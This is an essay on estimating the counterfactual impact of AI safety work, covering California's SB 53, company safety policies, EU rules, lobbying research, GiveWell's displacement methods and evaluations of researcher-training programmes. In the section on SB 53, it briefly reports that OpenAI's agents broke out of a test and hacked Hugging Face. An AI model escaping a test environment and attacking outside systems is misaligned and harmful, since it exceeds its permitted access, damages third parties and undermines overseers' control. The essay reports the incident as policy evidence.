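The veto delayed some state AI policy. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that SB 1047 would "very roughly" have sped up state AI policy by two years. That guess fits what happened to audits. SB 53 left them out, and in September 2026, two years after the veto, Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) reported in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* that Newsom had signed bills on independent audits.

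### What SB 53 added to existing practice

The second question is what companies would have done without the law. Senator Scott Wiener's office said that SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments", which Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made, to test their models and publish safety plans. This description was a good way to win votes, but it also suggests that companies were already doing much of what the law requires.

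The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) set out the bill's duties in its analysis. The first, second and fourth duties in the table apply in full only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

| Duty under SB 53 | Situation before the law | What the law adds |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and follow it | Leading companies published similar plans voluntarily | A legal duty to follow the plan, and a ban on misleading claims about it |
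| Publish a report with each new model | Many companies did so, but not consistently | A minimum standard, which existing model reports can meet |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days | No dedicated state system | A new duty, for a narrow set of incidents |
| Send the state regular summaries of risks from models used inside the company | No such state requirement | A new, confidential source of information |
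| Protect staff who report catastrophic dangers | State law protected people who reported illegal acts | Protection when the danger is legal, but only for staff who work on these risks |

The first two duties add the least at companies that were already careful and the most at companies that published little. The other three are harder to replace, since a company can't set up a government reporting system by itself.

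The reporting duty, however, added nothing in its first serious test. When OpenAI's agents broke out of a test in the summer of 2026 and hacked another company, Hugging Face, a state official said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The public learned about it because OpenAI disclosed it and let in outside investigators. The investigators agreed not to examine how well the company had responded, so the voluntary disclosure did not cover a question that a regulator would probably have asked. Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the hack, though he wrote that bill and was running for Congress when he said so.

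The threshold was high partly because opponents had won changes to the bill. According to the Assembly committee, Wiener met their concerns by limiting some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm, dropping independent audits that would have started in 2030, and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The lower penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. Wiener also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) considers those protections too narrow to be worth much.

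This list is better evidence of the opponents' influence than any available for the sponsors, because it compares the bill before and after the opponents objected. It also shows that asking only whether the law would have passed misses influence over what the law contains. A safety group that kept one strong clause in a bill that was certain to pass could have had more impact than one that rescued a weak bill.

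Ziosi and colleagues defend SB 53 on different grounds, mainly as a way to gather evidence about AI's risks that can inform later laws. They think California still needs better evaluation and fuller incident reports. On their view, most of the law's impact depends on whether later legislators use that evidence. But in August 2026 the chair of the Assembly committee said it was unclear whether any company was complying.

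### Voluntary commitments can weaken

The comparison with existing practice assumes that companies would have kept up that practice. Anthropic's record gives a reason to doubt this. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 committed the company to pause developing a model if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place first. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that dropped this commitment. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes one executive as saying that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

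Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons of its own for the change. Its tests couldn't show clearly whether a model had become dangerous enough to trigger the stricter rules, the political climate had turned against regulation, and no company could meet some of the highest requirements alone. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also commits Anthropic to regular public reports on risk, so it isn't weaker in every respect. But the blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think the company broke its word, and that some now regard all such commitments as worthless. By the end of May, Anthropic had revised the policy three more times.

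A law adds more if voluntary behaviour is getting worse. In the invented example, suppose companies do 90% of what the law requires in the first year without it, and that this share falls by ten points a year until it reaches zero. If the law comes two years late, the delay adds only 0.03 points of risk, because companies are still behaving fairly well. If the law never comes, the added risk is 0.55 points. The campaign's expected contribution is

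0.7 × 0.03 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.076 points

If companies had stayed at 90% throughout, the campaign's value would have been 0.024 points. The decline triples that value, most of which now comes from the chance that there would never have been a law without the campaign.

This argument works only if the law stops the decline, but SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic dropped its commitment. The law requires a large developer to follow its published plan. A developer that makes a material change has 30 days to publish the new version and explain why, but the new plan can be less strict than the old one. SB 53 therefore does much more to keep developers publishing plans than to keep those plans strict.

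Voluntary commitments can also lead to laws. Anthropic reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its first policy, and that the principles behind these policies informed SB 53, the RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* also treats company policies as a foundation for these rules. The designers of the early policies may therefore have had much of their impact through legislation, even though the same policies reduce what the legislation adds.

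### Europe's rules for general-purpose models

For the EU's AI Act, the answer to the first question depends on which part of the law you consider. The European Commission proposed the Act in 2021, before most people had heard of large language models, so some kind of AI law was coming. But negotiators added separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, only after the first draft. Campaigning for the Act as a whole therefore probably changed little. People who helped write the chapter on general-purpose models had more room to make a difference, though ChatGPT's success would have put pressure on the negotiators even without advocates.

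The second question has much the same answer as in California, because the risk plans in Europe's code of practice resemble those that leading companies already had. *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, by the law firm Steptoe, calls the EU's rules the closest existing legislation to SB 53 and advises companies to consider the two together. The European rules already applied when SB 53 took effect, so a company that sells in Europe had less to change.

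Overlapping laws still provide some insurance against repeal. If two laws each had an independent 20% chance of repeal, the chance of losing both would be 4%, compared with 20% for a single law. The chances may not be independent, though. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes the emerging consensus on safety plans as a "complex coevolution between governments and companies". If governments copy each other's rules, they may also copy each other's decisions to weaken them.

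### Public alarm and prepared drafts

Some people think advocates matter much less than events. In February 2026, Anthropic complained that discussion of AI safety had not yet attracted much interest in Washington. Seven months later, after the OpenAI hack and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, the subject was on the cover of *Time*. OpenAI, which had opposed both of Wiener's bills, now called for SB 53 to be stronger. In November, the Democrats won both houses of Congress.

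Hashim (2026) argues in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI decided few votes outside some local contests, but that the election result made strong federal legislation much more likely. He expects Congress to pass a bill in early 2027 that sets tough safety standards and requires testing of the most powerful models, although the president would still have to sign it. If he is right, an election decided mostly by other issues may do more for AI safety law than years of advocacy.

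*The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, but those voters might have voted the same way anyway. It also reports that groups wary of the AI industry spent $44.4 million, compared with $27.9 million on the industry's side, and that all 11 candidates targeted by two of those groups lost. But a landslide decides many races by itself, so the groups' record doesn't show how much their money added.

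Public alarm doesn't always lead to a law. Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026) summarises the technology journalist Casey Newton's warning that the outcry over social media after 2016 never produced meaningful regulation from Congress. Judges and juries did most of the regulating instead.

Alarm can also produce the wrong law. By Gage's count, voters sided against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres. But a county ban on data centres does nothing to get dangerous models tested, and Newton notes that companies can build elsewhere.

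Advocates reply that attention only creates an opportunity, and that legislators then tend to use whatever is ready. Hashim's forecast itself starts from the FRONTIER Act, a bill that two members of the House had already written, and CSIS finds that people drafting federal proposals are borrowing from the state laws. LawAI, a legal research group, recommends building institutions, sources of information and legal powers in advance, so that governments can respond competently when they need to. It calls this "radical optionality".

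Suppose there is a 60% chance of a surge in public concern. A surge leads to a strong law half the time if a good bill and trained staff are ready, and a fifth of the time if they aren't. Preparation then raises the chance of a strong law by 0.6 × (0.5 − 0.2), or 18 percentage points. If the surge were certain, preparation would add 30 points. Public alarm can therefore make advocates more useful, provided they prepared for it and nobody else would have.

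### How often lobbying changes the outcome

Stories about successful campaigns are a poor guide to the average campaign, because people rarely write about bills that failed. In *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) avoided this problem by choosing issues at random. They sampled Washington lobbyists, with the most active organisations more likely to be selected, and asked each which issue they had worked on most recently. This produced 98 issues, from trade with China to payments for social workers in nursing homes. The researchers interviewed more than 300 people between 1999 and 2002, identified 2,221 advocates, and followed each issue for four years.

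Policy stayed the same on almost seven in ten issues after two years, and on six in ten after four. When policy changed, large changes were more than twice as common as modest ones. The side with more money, members or famous allies was only slightly more likely to win, and none of those links was statistically significant. Having allies in government and supporting existing policy were better predictors of success.

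Public attention hardly predicted policy change. The correlation was 0.04 after two years and 0.11 after four, so attention accounted for about 1% of the variation at most. On the few issues that received the most attention, large changes were slightly more common than no change, but there were only four large changes, and three of them were major initiatives of the president. This is some evidence that alarm alone is not enough to change policy, and a reason to take the president's position seriously when forecasting an AI law.

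These figures don't measure counterfactual impact directly. Many lobbyists wanted no change, so the six in ten issues that stayed the same include their successes. Some of the other four in ten would have changed without any lobbying. The weak link between spending and outcomes doesn't show that a side could have done as well without spending. Baumgartner and colleagues found that strong forces on one side draw out strong opponents, so each may have to spend heavily just to keep the other from gaining an advantage.

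AI policy has some of the same features. Anthropic and OpenAI were on opposite sides of SB 53, and the bill's main advocate was a senator. But lobbying spending isn't always balanced. According to Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun*, Meta spent $5.8 million on federal lobbying in one quarter of 2025 and Nvidia $1.9 million, compared with about $1 million for Anthropic and slightly less for OpenAI. Those totals include lobbying on matters unrelated to safety.

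A funder can use the four-in-ten figure as a rough starting point. The contribution of 0.24 points in the invented example assumed that the campaign succeeded. If the campaign has a 40% chance of success, and achieves nothing if it fails, its expected contribution before it starts is about 0.1 points. SB 1047 is a reason to raise that estimate, because a defeated bill can help a later law pass.

Campaigns also tend to last longer than grants. On two-thirds of the 98 issues, advocates had been working for at least two years before the study began, and on 87 of the 98 they continued after the study's first two years. The Progressive Policy Institute concludes that success takes patience and being ready when a rare opportunity comes. A donor who pays for one year of a campaign is therefore usually funding part of a much longer effort, and needs to ask who would have paid for that year otherwise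 and who will pay for the next.

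## How counterfactual contribution can be estimated

GiveWell and 80,000 Hours moved in opposite directions on whether to estimate baselines. In 2011 GiveWell counted every dollar spent on a programme equally, whoever paid it. Its staff knew so little about how funders influence each other that they expected a simple rule to produce the smallest errors. By the end of 2017 they were quantifying displacement for every charity they recommended. 80,000 Hours started with replaceability as a key idea, but by 2015 Todd thought the baseline was usually too uncertain to estimate without a lot of research into the particular job.

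He preferred proxies that are easier to judge, such as how well a person fits the job. Fit can partly substitute for an estimate of replaceability, since someone unusually good at a job is probably hard to replace.

GiveWell and Todd agree that the baseline is very uncertain, but they disagree about whether a rough estimate is better than none. When a reader asked why GiveWell put the chance of another funder stepping in at 20%, rather than 5% or 80%, a staff member replied that GiveWell has to decide on grants and so needs a best guess. Whether such a guess is better than none depends partly on the method used to make it.

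### Scenario trees

To build a scenario tree, a funder lists what could happen without its grant, gives each possibility a probability, works out what the grant would add in each case, and averages the results, weighted by probability.

GiveWell's 2024 figures, which measure good in "units of value", provide a worked example. A dollar given in cash to poor households produces 0.0034 units, and a dollar given to a programme that just meets GiveWell's usual standard produces ten times as much, or 0.034. GiveWell guesses that a dollar freed at the Global Fund produces 0.015 units. In this example, a $1 million grant goes to a programme that just meets the standard, and there is a 65% chance that the Global Fund would otherwise have paid.

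| Without the grant | Probability | What the grant adds | Probability × amount added |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Global Fund pays for the programme | 65% | 15,000 units, from the Global Fund's next project | 9,750 |
| Nobody pays for the programme | 35% | 34,000 units, from the programme itself | 11,900 |
| Expected contribution | | | 21,650 |

The grant adds 64% of the programme's gross value. It would add only 48% if it displaced money from Gavi, a vaccine funder whose freed dollars GiveWell values at 0.007 units each.

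The value of freed resources, v, is 0.44 in the table, because 0.015 is 44% of 0.034. For the malaria medicine in the earlier Sokoto example, GiveWell put v for the Global Fund at only 0.14, because that programme is about three times as good as the one in the table. A funder therefore can't use the same estimate of v for the Global Fund in every grant.

The answer also depends on how the funder treats other people's costs. In GiveWell's earlier example, a charity spends $5,000, a government adds $5,000, and together they save 1,000 lives. GiveWell's 2011 method counts both sums, for a cost of $10 per life. Its method from 2014 to 2016 would have halved the government's costs, because the government's money would otherwise have done half as much good, and the result would have been $7.50. Its current method subtracts the 250 lives the government would have saved anyway and counts only the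 charity's costs, which gives about $6.67.

When GiveWell stopped counting all costs equally and adopted the current method, its estimate of the cost-effectiveness of the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative (SCI) doubled. GiveWell estimated that governments and drug companies bore about 60% of the costs of the deworming programmes SCI supported, and that they would mostly have used those resources for something less valuable. The estimate for the Against Malaria Foundation fell to 0.8 times its previous value because the foundation displaced some other funders. Estimates for most of the other charities changed by less.

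GiveWell warns that precise figures can give a false impression of certainty. Its model covers only short-run effects, so it leaves out the chance that a government will later adopt a programme that a charity has shown to work. This omission could be large for AI safety, because much of the value of funding the first independent tests of AI models might come from governments later requiring such tests.

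### Following up the projects a funder turned down

A funder can check its guesses by finding out what happened to projects it considered but didn't fund. GiveWell's *What Happened in Areas Where AMF Considered Funding a Distribution* (2016) did this for five bed net distribution plans that AMF discussed in 2012 and 2013.

| Country | Delay after AMF dropped out | Who paid instead |
|---|---|---|
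| Nigeria | A couple of months | The World Bank, or the Global Fund and a US government programme |
| Senegal | About 6 months | The same US programme, with savings from cheaper nets |
| Sierra Leone | 6 to 9 months | The Global Fund, with money from other malaria work, and several others |
| Togo | At least 18 months | The Red Cross and the United Nations Foundation |
| Cameroon | About 3 years | The Global Fund and the government, for a campaign still to come |

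Someone else eventually paid or promised to pay in all five countries, although some areas of Togo with less malaria went without nets. Displacement looks almost total if all of this funding counts, however late. But the money arrived promptly only in Nigeria, so the displacement share is 0.2 if a late distribution counts as none.

The lengths of the delays give a more useful figure. If countries replace their nets every three years, a six-month delay removes a sixth of the protection. The average loss across the five countries is about 39%, which makes d about 0.61. In 2018 GiveWell guessed that the next distribution AMF might fund had a 40% chance of going unfunded without AMF. The two figures are close, but five cases are too few for that to mean much.

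Some of the delays did harm that a list of funders wouldn't show. Sierra Leone's nets arrived during an Ebola outbreak. Malaria cases rose in Cameroon in 2015, and one expert thought this was probably because old nets had decayed.

This method can mislead because funders don't turn projects down at random. If AMF dropped countries where other funders seemed ready to pay, the five cases overstate how much its money displaced other funding in the projects it kept. If it dropped countries where the government was hard to work with, some of the delays may have had nothing to do with money. GiveWell hadn't fully investigated what caused the delays.

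The same kind of guess now affects much larger grants. *GiveWell just announced the biggest grant in its history* reports that a recent grant covers 92 million nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and that GiveWell thought nobody else would have paid for half of them.

An AI safety foundation could, with little effort, follow up its rejected applications and record whether each project went ahead, when, at what size and with whose money. The applications it came closest to approving would be the best evidence of what would have happened to the approved projects without its grants.

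### Asking participants what they would have done

Programmes that train AI safety researchers usually estimate their impact by asking the people they trained. In 2024 MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 people (46%) replied. When asked about their publications, 78% said these "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. Asked separately about timing, 10% said MATS had brought publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months.

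The 78% combines "possibly" and "probably" answers, which can mean very different things. "Possibly" could mean a 20% chance that the paper would not have existed, while "probably" means a chance above half. The figure would be much more useful if MATS reported the two answers separately or asked for a percentage.

Programs can also ask participants the more concrete question of what they would have done instead. When MATS asked this about the winter of 2023–24, 24% of fellows said they might have done independent alignment research without a mentor, and 13% said they might have done it with one. Fellows also said they might have worked at a technology company on something other than alignment (21%) or taken classes (13%). They could choose several answers, so these groups may overlap. For the first two groups, MATS mainly improved or sped up research they would have attempted anyway. For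 those who would have stayed at a technology company, it may have determined whether they joined the field.

ARENA, a five-week course in London that teaches machine learning skills for AI safety, asks participants how long they would have needed to learn the material alone. The 26 people who finished in June 2026 guessed an average of 9.6 weeks. By that estimate, the course saved each person an average of 4.6 weeks, or about 2.3 years of work for the whole group. The estimate assumes they would have finished the material alone. One participant said the main benefit was the structure and motivation to do it at all, so for that person the course may have added all of the learning.

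ARENA also reports that six participants left with full-time AI safety jobs starting within four months, but all six had their offers before the course began. Reporting only the number of jobs would have wrongly credited the course with them.

Many programmes publish less than this. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) audited 17 programmes and found that only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, claimed that 25% of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months, but did not define such a role or explain how it got the figure.

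Surveys tend to exaggerate a programme's contribution. People who did well are more likely to reply, which is why an unsigned analysis of a later alumni survey treats the results as an upper bound on MATS' impact. People who liked the programme may also want to please those who ran it, and participants can only guess what they would have done without it. Many were already heading into the field, and in the 2024 survey 30% said they would have come to MATS without any stipend. Thomas-Walters suggests that MATS may therefore be measuring how well it selects motivated people rather than what it adds to them.

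### One programme, several answers

A study of AI Safety Camp, which puts newcomers into research teams for a few weeks, shows how much the choice of method matters. In an EA Forum post, Holton and Yagudin of the consultancy Arb Research used four methods to estimate what share of participants became safety researchers because of the camp.

| Method | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| People who published on AI after the camp but not before | 21 of 101, or 20.8% |
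| The same group, leaving out people who already had research experience in AI or related fields | 8 of 101, or 7.9% |
| Survey respondents who called the camp pivotal | 4 of 24, or 16.7% |
| The same four people, assuming the camp changed nobody who didn't reply | 4 of 249, or 1.6% |

The highest conversion rate in the table is 13 times the lowest. Holton and Yagudin settled on a rate of 5 to 10%, with 70% confidence. For a camp of 100 people costing between $60,000 and $300,000 a year, this gives a cost of $6,000 to $60,000 for each new researcher. Using the highest and lowest rates in the table widens the range to between about $2,900 and $187,500. Holton and Yagudin compare the cost per researcher with the $53,000 a year that one fund typically pays someone to learn safety research skills. Whether the camp looks like good value by that comparison depends on which estimate is used.

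The camp's organisers commissioned the study, and Arb's directors had attended the camp. But Thomas-Walters notes that it is the only external assessment any of the 17 programmes has commissioned and published in full.

None of the four methods accounts for displacement in the jobs the new researchers take. If those jobs are as contested as the typical fellowship places described earlier, where only 24% of a fellow's work is a gain, eight new researchers add about as much to the field as two whose jobs would otherwise have gone unfilled.

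Employers can judge better than participants who else would have been hired. Thomas-Walters proposes asking hiring managers, when they make an offer, who else was in the final group and what they would have done if the person they chose had not applied. Todd told job-seekers to ask the same question. If programmes collected the answers for hundreds of jobs, they could estimate how long posts stay empty and how much worse the runner-up usually is. 80,000 Hours has done something similar, identifying 15 cases in which it found a candidate the employer had not otherwise been considering.

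### Comparing people on either side of a cut-off

A programme can avoid relying on people's guesses by comparing what applicants who scored just above and just below its cut-off for acceptance are doing a year or two later. If the two groups were about equally promising when they applied, a jump in outcomes at the cut-off is probably due to the programme. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design and have used it to study research grants and start-up programmes.

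Thomas-Walters found no published comparison of this or any other kind at the 17 AI safety programmes. Yet all of them score their applicants, reject most of them and keep their contact details. Information about who works at safety organisations is usually public, so a programme could do much of the comparison without a survey, though it would need a legal basis for using applicants' data this way.

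The comparison works best when selection near the cut-off is close to random, as it may well be in AI safety. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher who rated 60 junior researchers twice. The average rating hardly changed, but individual ratings typically changed by more than a point out of ten. The first time, the researcher rated one of the two strongest performers "below average". MATS (2026) put about 63 people on the waiting list for its summer programme, and they could serve as a comparison group because its applications predict later performance so poorly.

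The biggest practical problem is that few people are near the cut-off. Suppose 65% of the people just above it are working full-time in AI safety 18 months later, compared with 50% of those just below. With 60 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from about −3 to +33 percentage points, which includes zero. An 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size would require about 170 people in each group, so most programmes would have to combine their data.

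A clear difference between fellows and rejected applicants could still be misleading. If the two groups compete for the same jobs, a fellowship may only decide who gets them. The fellows would then do better by 15 points even if the field gained no workers. Rejected applicants may also join other programmes. In that case the study measures what one programme adds when the others exist, which could be very little even if the programmes are valuable together.

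A commenter who works with ML4Good, which runs AI safety training camps, also objected that the camps exist mostly for the best three or so of their 15 participants. Those three may have more impact than the other 12 combined, and nobody just below the cut-off is comparable to them. Thomas-Walters replied that the best applicants are also the most likely to enter the field without help. Comparing participants with applicants just below the cut-off can therefore help a funder decide whether a programme should accept 70 people instead of 60, but it can't settle whether the programme should exist.

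### Lotteries and their problems

Other commenters suggested choosing at random among the best applicants, which would make those accepted and those rejected alike on average. Ryan Kidd of MATS was reluctant because mentors volunteer their time and choose their own fellows, the most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear, and he thinks there are only a few years left in which a weaker cohort could do lasting damage. Thomas-Walters pointed out that looking back at past applicants avoids all three problems. Kidd also said that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS's impact in detail but never published the results.

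Random assignment doesn't guarantee a clear answer either. Animal Advocacy Careers' *Evidence from two studies of EA careers advice interventions* describes two randomised trials of advice for people who want to help animals. In one, the charity invited 68 of 134 applicants to an hour-long careers call. In the other, it gave 161 of 321 applicants a place on an online course. It told the rest that it couldn't offer them the service, and surveyed both groups six months after they applied.

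The people offered help reported more progress on most measures. But many people never completed the second survey, and more of them came from the control groups. If the control-group members who had made progress were less likely to reply, the comparison exaggerated the effect. When another research organisation reanalysed the data with different methods, it found effects of similar size, but none was statistically significant. Animal Advocacy Careers also looked up participants' jobs on LinkedIn, which doesn't depend on people answering a survey.

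### Finding projects that would have gone ahead anyway

Economists who study subsidies have a method for identifying some displacement without asking anyone about it. *Do carbon offsets offset carbon?* (Calel, Colmer and colleagues, 2021) applied it to Indian wind farms that received carbon credits from a United Nations programme. The farms sold the credits to polluters in richer countries, who could then emit more. If a farm would have been built anyway, its credits raised global emissions.

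To qualify, a developer had to show that the farm would be profitable enough only with the credits. The developer did the calculation, and the officials often couldn't verify it. Asking a grant applicant whether the project would go ahead without the grant has the same weakness, because the applicant, like the developer, knows which answer brings in money.

Calel and colleagues instead looked for subsidised wind farms that were clearly better investments than farms built without the subsidy. They assume a subsidised farm would have been built anyway if someone built an unsubsidised farm in the same state and year that was smaller, less windy and further from the electricity grid. If the worse site was worth developing without the subsidy, the better one must have been too.

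For example, the programme supported a 91.8-megawatt farm at Jangi, in Gujarat, in 2011. That same year, without the credits, a developer completed a 7.5-megawatt farm ten miles away. The smaller site would produce about 5% less power per megawatt and was three miles further from a substation.

Of the 472 subsidised farms, 265 failed this test, and they accounted for 52% of the approved credits. Calel and colleagues estimate that these credits added 28 million tonnes of carbon dioxide to the atmosphere, if polluters used them all. Giving out the credits by lottery would have wasted fewer of them. The researchers had deliberately chosen a setting where experts expected the programme to work well. The 2025 version of their paper has the same 52% figure.

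The true displacement share could be higher than 52%, because the test catches only the obvious cases. A farm that would have been built anyway passes if nobody built a worse one nearby that year. The test could also wrongly fail a farm that had a hidden disadvantage, such as trouble getting a loan. To allow for this, the researchers reduced the estimated power output of the subsidised farms and raised their connection costs by up to 20%, and got similar results.

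An AI safety funder could try the same test on its grants. If a team with less experience, a weaker record and fewer contacts carried out a similar project that year without a grant, a stronger team that got one might have managed without it too. But the test is less reliable for people than for wind farms. A windy site has no better alternative use, whereas a strong researcher who doesn't get a grant may take a job at Anthropic while a weaker one carries on unpaid. The grant could therefore have been necessary for the stronger team even though the weaker one managed without it. The test also measures only displacement, so the funder would still have to estimate what effect the freed resources would have.

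### Tracing how a law came about

There are too few AI laws for comparisons like these, so an evaluator has to study how each one came about. Political scientists call this process tracing. The evaluator lists the rival explanations for an outcome, works out what evidence should exist if each were true, and looks for that evidence. Each search tests an explanation, and the strength of the test depends on how likely the evidence would be if the explanation were true and how likely it would be if the explanation were false.

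An evaluator might think there is a 30% chance that a safety group caused a senator to add a clause to a bill. The probabilities in this table are invented.

| Type of test | Evidence sought | Chance of finding it if the group was the cause | Chance if it wasn't | New estimate if found | New estimate if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | The senator praises the group | 60% | 40% | 39% | 22% |
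| Hoop | The group met the senator's staff before the change | 95% | 50% | 45% | 4% |
| Smoking gun | The clause copies unusual wording from the group's memo | 40% | 2% | 90% | 21% |
| Doubly decisive | A complete staff record names the group as the source of the change | 95% | 2% | 95% | 2% |

A hoop test is most useful when a claim fails it. A group that first contacted the senator after the change is very unlikely to have caused it, but many groups meet a senator's staff without changing anything. A smoking-gun test is most useful when a claim passes it. Copied wording is strong evidence of influence, but its absence proves little, because staff often rewrite what they are given.

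The history of SB 53, California's AI safety law, contains evidence of both kinds. The Assembly committee's record of the concessions the bill's author made to opponents is close to a smoking gun for the opponents' influence. The claim that the failed 2024 bill led to the 2025 law passes a hoop test, because the events happened in the right order, but the governor might have appointed his experts even without the 2024 bill.

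Process tracing can show that a campaign helped cause a law without showing that the law depended on it. Suppose a safety group drafted a clause that became law, and a second group had a similar draft ready. Perfect records would trace the clause to the first group, but they might omit the second group's draft because nobody needed it. An evaluator should therefore also look for others who were ready to act, and ask what they would have done without the campaign.

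### When conditional forecasts mislead

Another approach is to ask forecasters how likely a catastrophe is if a law passes and how likely it is if the law doesn't pass. The difference between the two answers may not be the law's effect, because countries that pass the law may differ in other ways from countries that don't, and those differences also affect the answers.

A hypothetical example shows how badly this can go wrong. Suppose AI is equally likely to turn out alarming or reassuring over the next few years. Without a law, the risk of catastrophe is 12% in the alarming case and 4% in the reassuring one. A law would cut the risk by a quarter in either case. Legislators pass it 80% of the time if AI is alarming and 10% if it is reassuring.

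If we learn that the law has passed, AI is probably alarming, and the risk is

(0.40 × 9% + 0.05 × 3%) / 0.45 = 8.3%

If we learn that it has not passed, AI is probably reassuring, and the risk is

(0.10 × 12% + 0.45 × 4%) / 0.55 = 5.5%

Passing the law in both cases instead of neither would lower the average risk from 8% to 6%. Both forecasts are correct, but comparing them makes the law appear to raise the risk by almost three points.

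The error can also exaggerate a law's benefits. A government competent enough to pass a good AI law may also run better safety institutes and negotiate better with other countries. Risk would then be lower where the law passes even if the law did nothing.

The survey of 272 experts described earlier includes a pair of forecasts of this kind, a 17% chance of catastrophe from misalignment under business as usual and a 9% chance with pragmatic efforts to prevent it. If the experts imagined the same world with those efforts added, the eight-point gap is their estimate of how much the efforts would reduce the risk. But part of the gap comes from other differences between the two worlds if the experts imagined the kind of world in which people make such efforts.

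Forecasters can reduce the problem by holding the circumstances fixed. They might specify the state of AI and politics on the day of a vote, then estimate the risk if a single undecided senator votes yes and the risk if that senator votes no. In the example, a forecaster who already knew that AI was alarming would answer 9% with the law and 12% without it, which gives the right effect for that case. The answers would still be guesses about events nobody has observed.

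### Dividing a field's impact by its headcount

Someone choosing a career may try to estimate their impact by dividing what the field achieves by the number of people in it. One forum contributor did this for AI safety, starting from a 10% chance that alignment researchers would avert a disaster in the scenarios where their work mattered. If 1,000 people share that 10%, each appears to contribute 0.01 percentage points.

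A commenter pointed out that this gives the average contribution, but the decision depends on what one more person would add. The first few researchers probably take the most promising projects, so a field of 500 people would have much more than half the chance of success of a field of 1,000. The commenter suggested estimating how much each doubling of the field's total effort reduces the risk.

If the chance of success rises by 2 percentage points with each doubling, for instance, one more person in a field of N people adds about

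2 / (N × ln 2) percentage points

With 1,000 people this is about 0.003 points, or less than a third of the average. The contributor accepted the criticism and added a correction to the calculation.

Another commenter doubted that anyone could know how success depends on the size of a field. A gifted researcher might achieve little alone but a great deal with an organisation built around them, so the next person could sometimes add more than the average. This is a fair objection to any precise formula, but it doesn't justify using the average, which would match the next person's contribution only by luck.

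This correction is separate from displacement. The 0.003 points is the field's gain from one more worker. If the newcomer takes a post that someone else would have filled, the field may gain less than one worker, so the figure also needs to be multiplied by 1 − d(1 − v).

### How much uncertainty about displacement matters

Because there are so many rough methods, a careful estimator will often get a range of values for d and v. Three plausible combinations show how much the result can vary.

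| | d | v | Share of gross efficacy that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy displacement, little use for freed resources | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.19 |
| Middle case | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Light displacement, good use for freed resources | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.96 |

The highest figure is about five times the lowest, but most of the difference is between the first two rows. Someone who assumes the middle case will underestimate the impact by only about 22% if the third row is correct, but will overestimate it about fourfold if the first is correct. Checking for heavy displacement is therefore worthwhile even when a precise estimate is impossible.

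Experts can disagree just as much about gross effects. In their argument over RLHF, Christiano guessed that ChatGPT's release had brought powerful AI forward by 1 to 4 weeks, while Habryka guessed 8 to 16 weeks. The midpoints of these ranges differ by a factor of almost five. Commenting on Thomas-Walters's audit, Kidd mentions a more basic disagreement about whether RLHF has been good or bad for safety, which no estimate of its inventors' replaceability can settle.

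For many safety projects, the range for g may be even wider. If a testing team might remove anywhere from 0.01% to 1% of the risk, and displacement leaves between 0.19 and 0.96 of that, the net efficacy could be anywhere from 0.0019% to 0.96%, a range of about 500 to 1. Knowing g exactly would narrow this to 5 to 1, while knowing d and v exactly would only narrow it to 100 to 1. A donor who is unsure whether testing works at all should usually investigate that first, and Todd's proxies may be good enough for the rest.

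Displacement matters more when g is roughly the same for every option. A donor choosing between two similar testing teams may not know how much risk either would remove, but can still ask whether another foundation is about to fund one of them. If the first team fits the top row of the table and the second fits the bottom row, a grant to the second adds five times as much, whatever the value of g.

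It can also dominate when d and v are extreme. With d at 0.99 and v at 0.01, only 2% of the gross effect remains, about a fiftieth of the figure in the bottom row. This is close to what happens when a donor pays for a project that a company was already committed to, and the company has no other useful plans for the money. With d at 0.9 and v at −0.5, the multiplier is −0.35, so funding even an excellent project does net harm. A donor who suspects that a project will free a company's engineers for more dangerous work needs to know what those engineers will do next before deciding whether to give.
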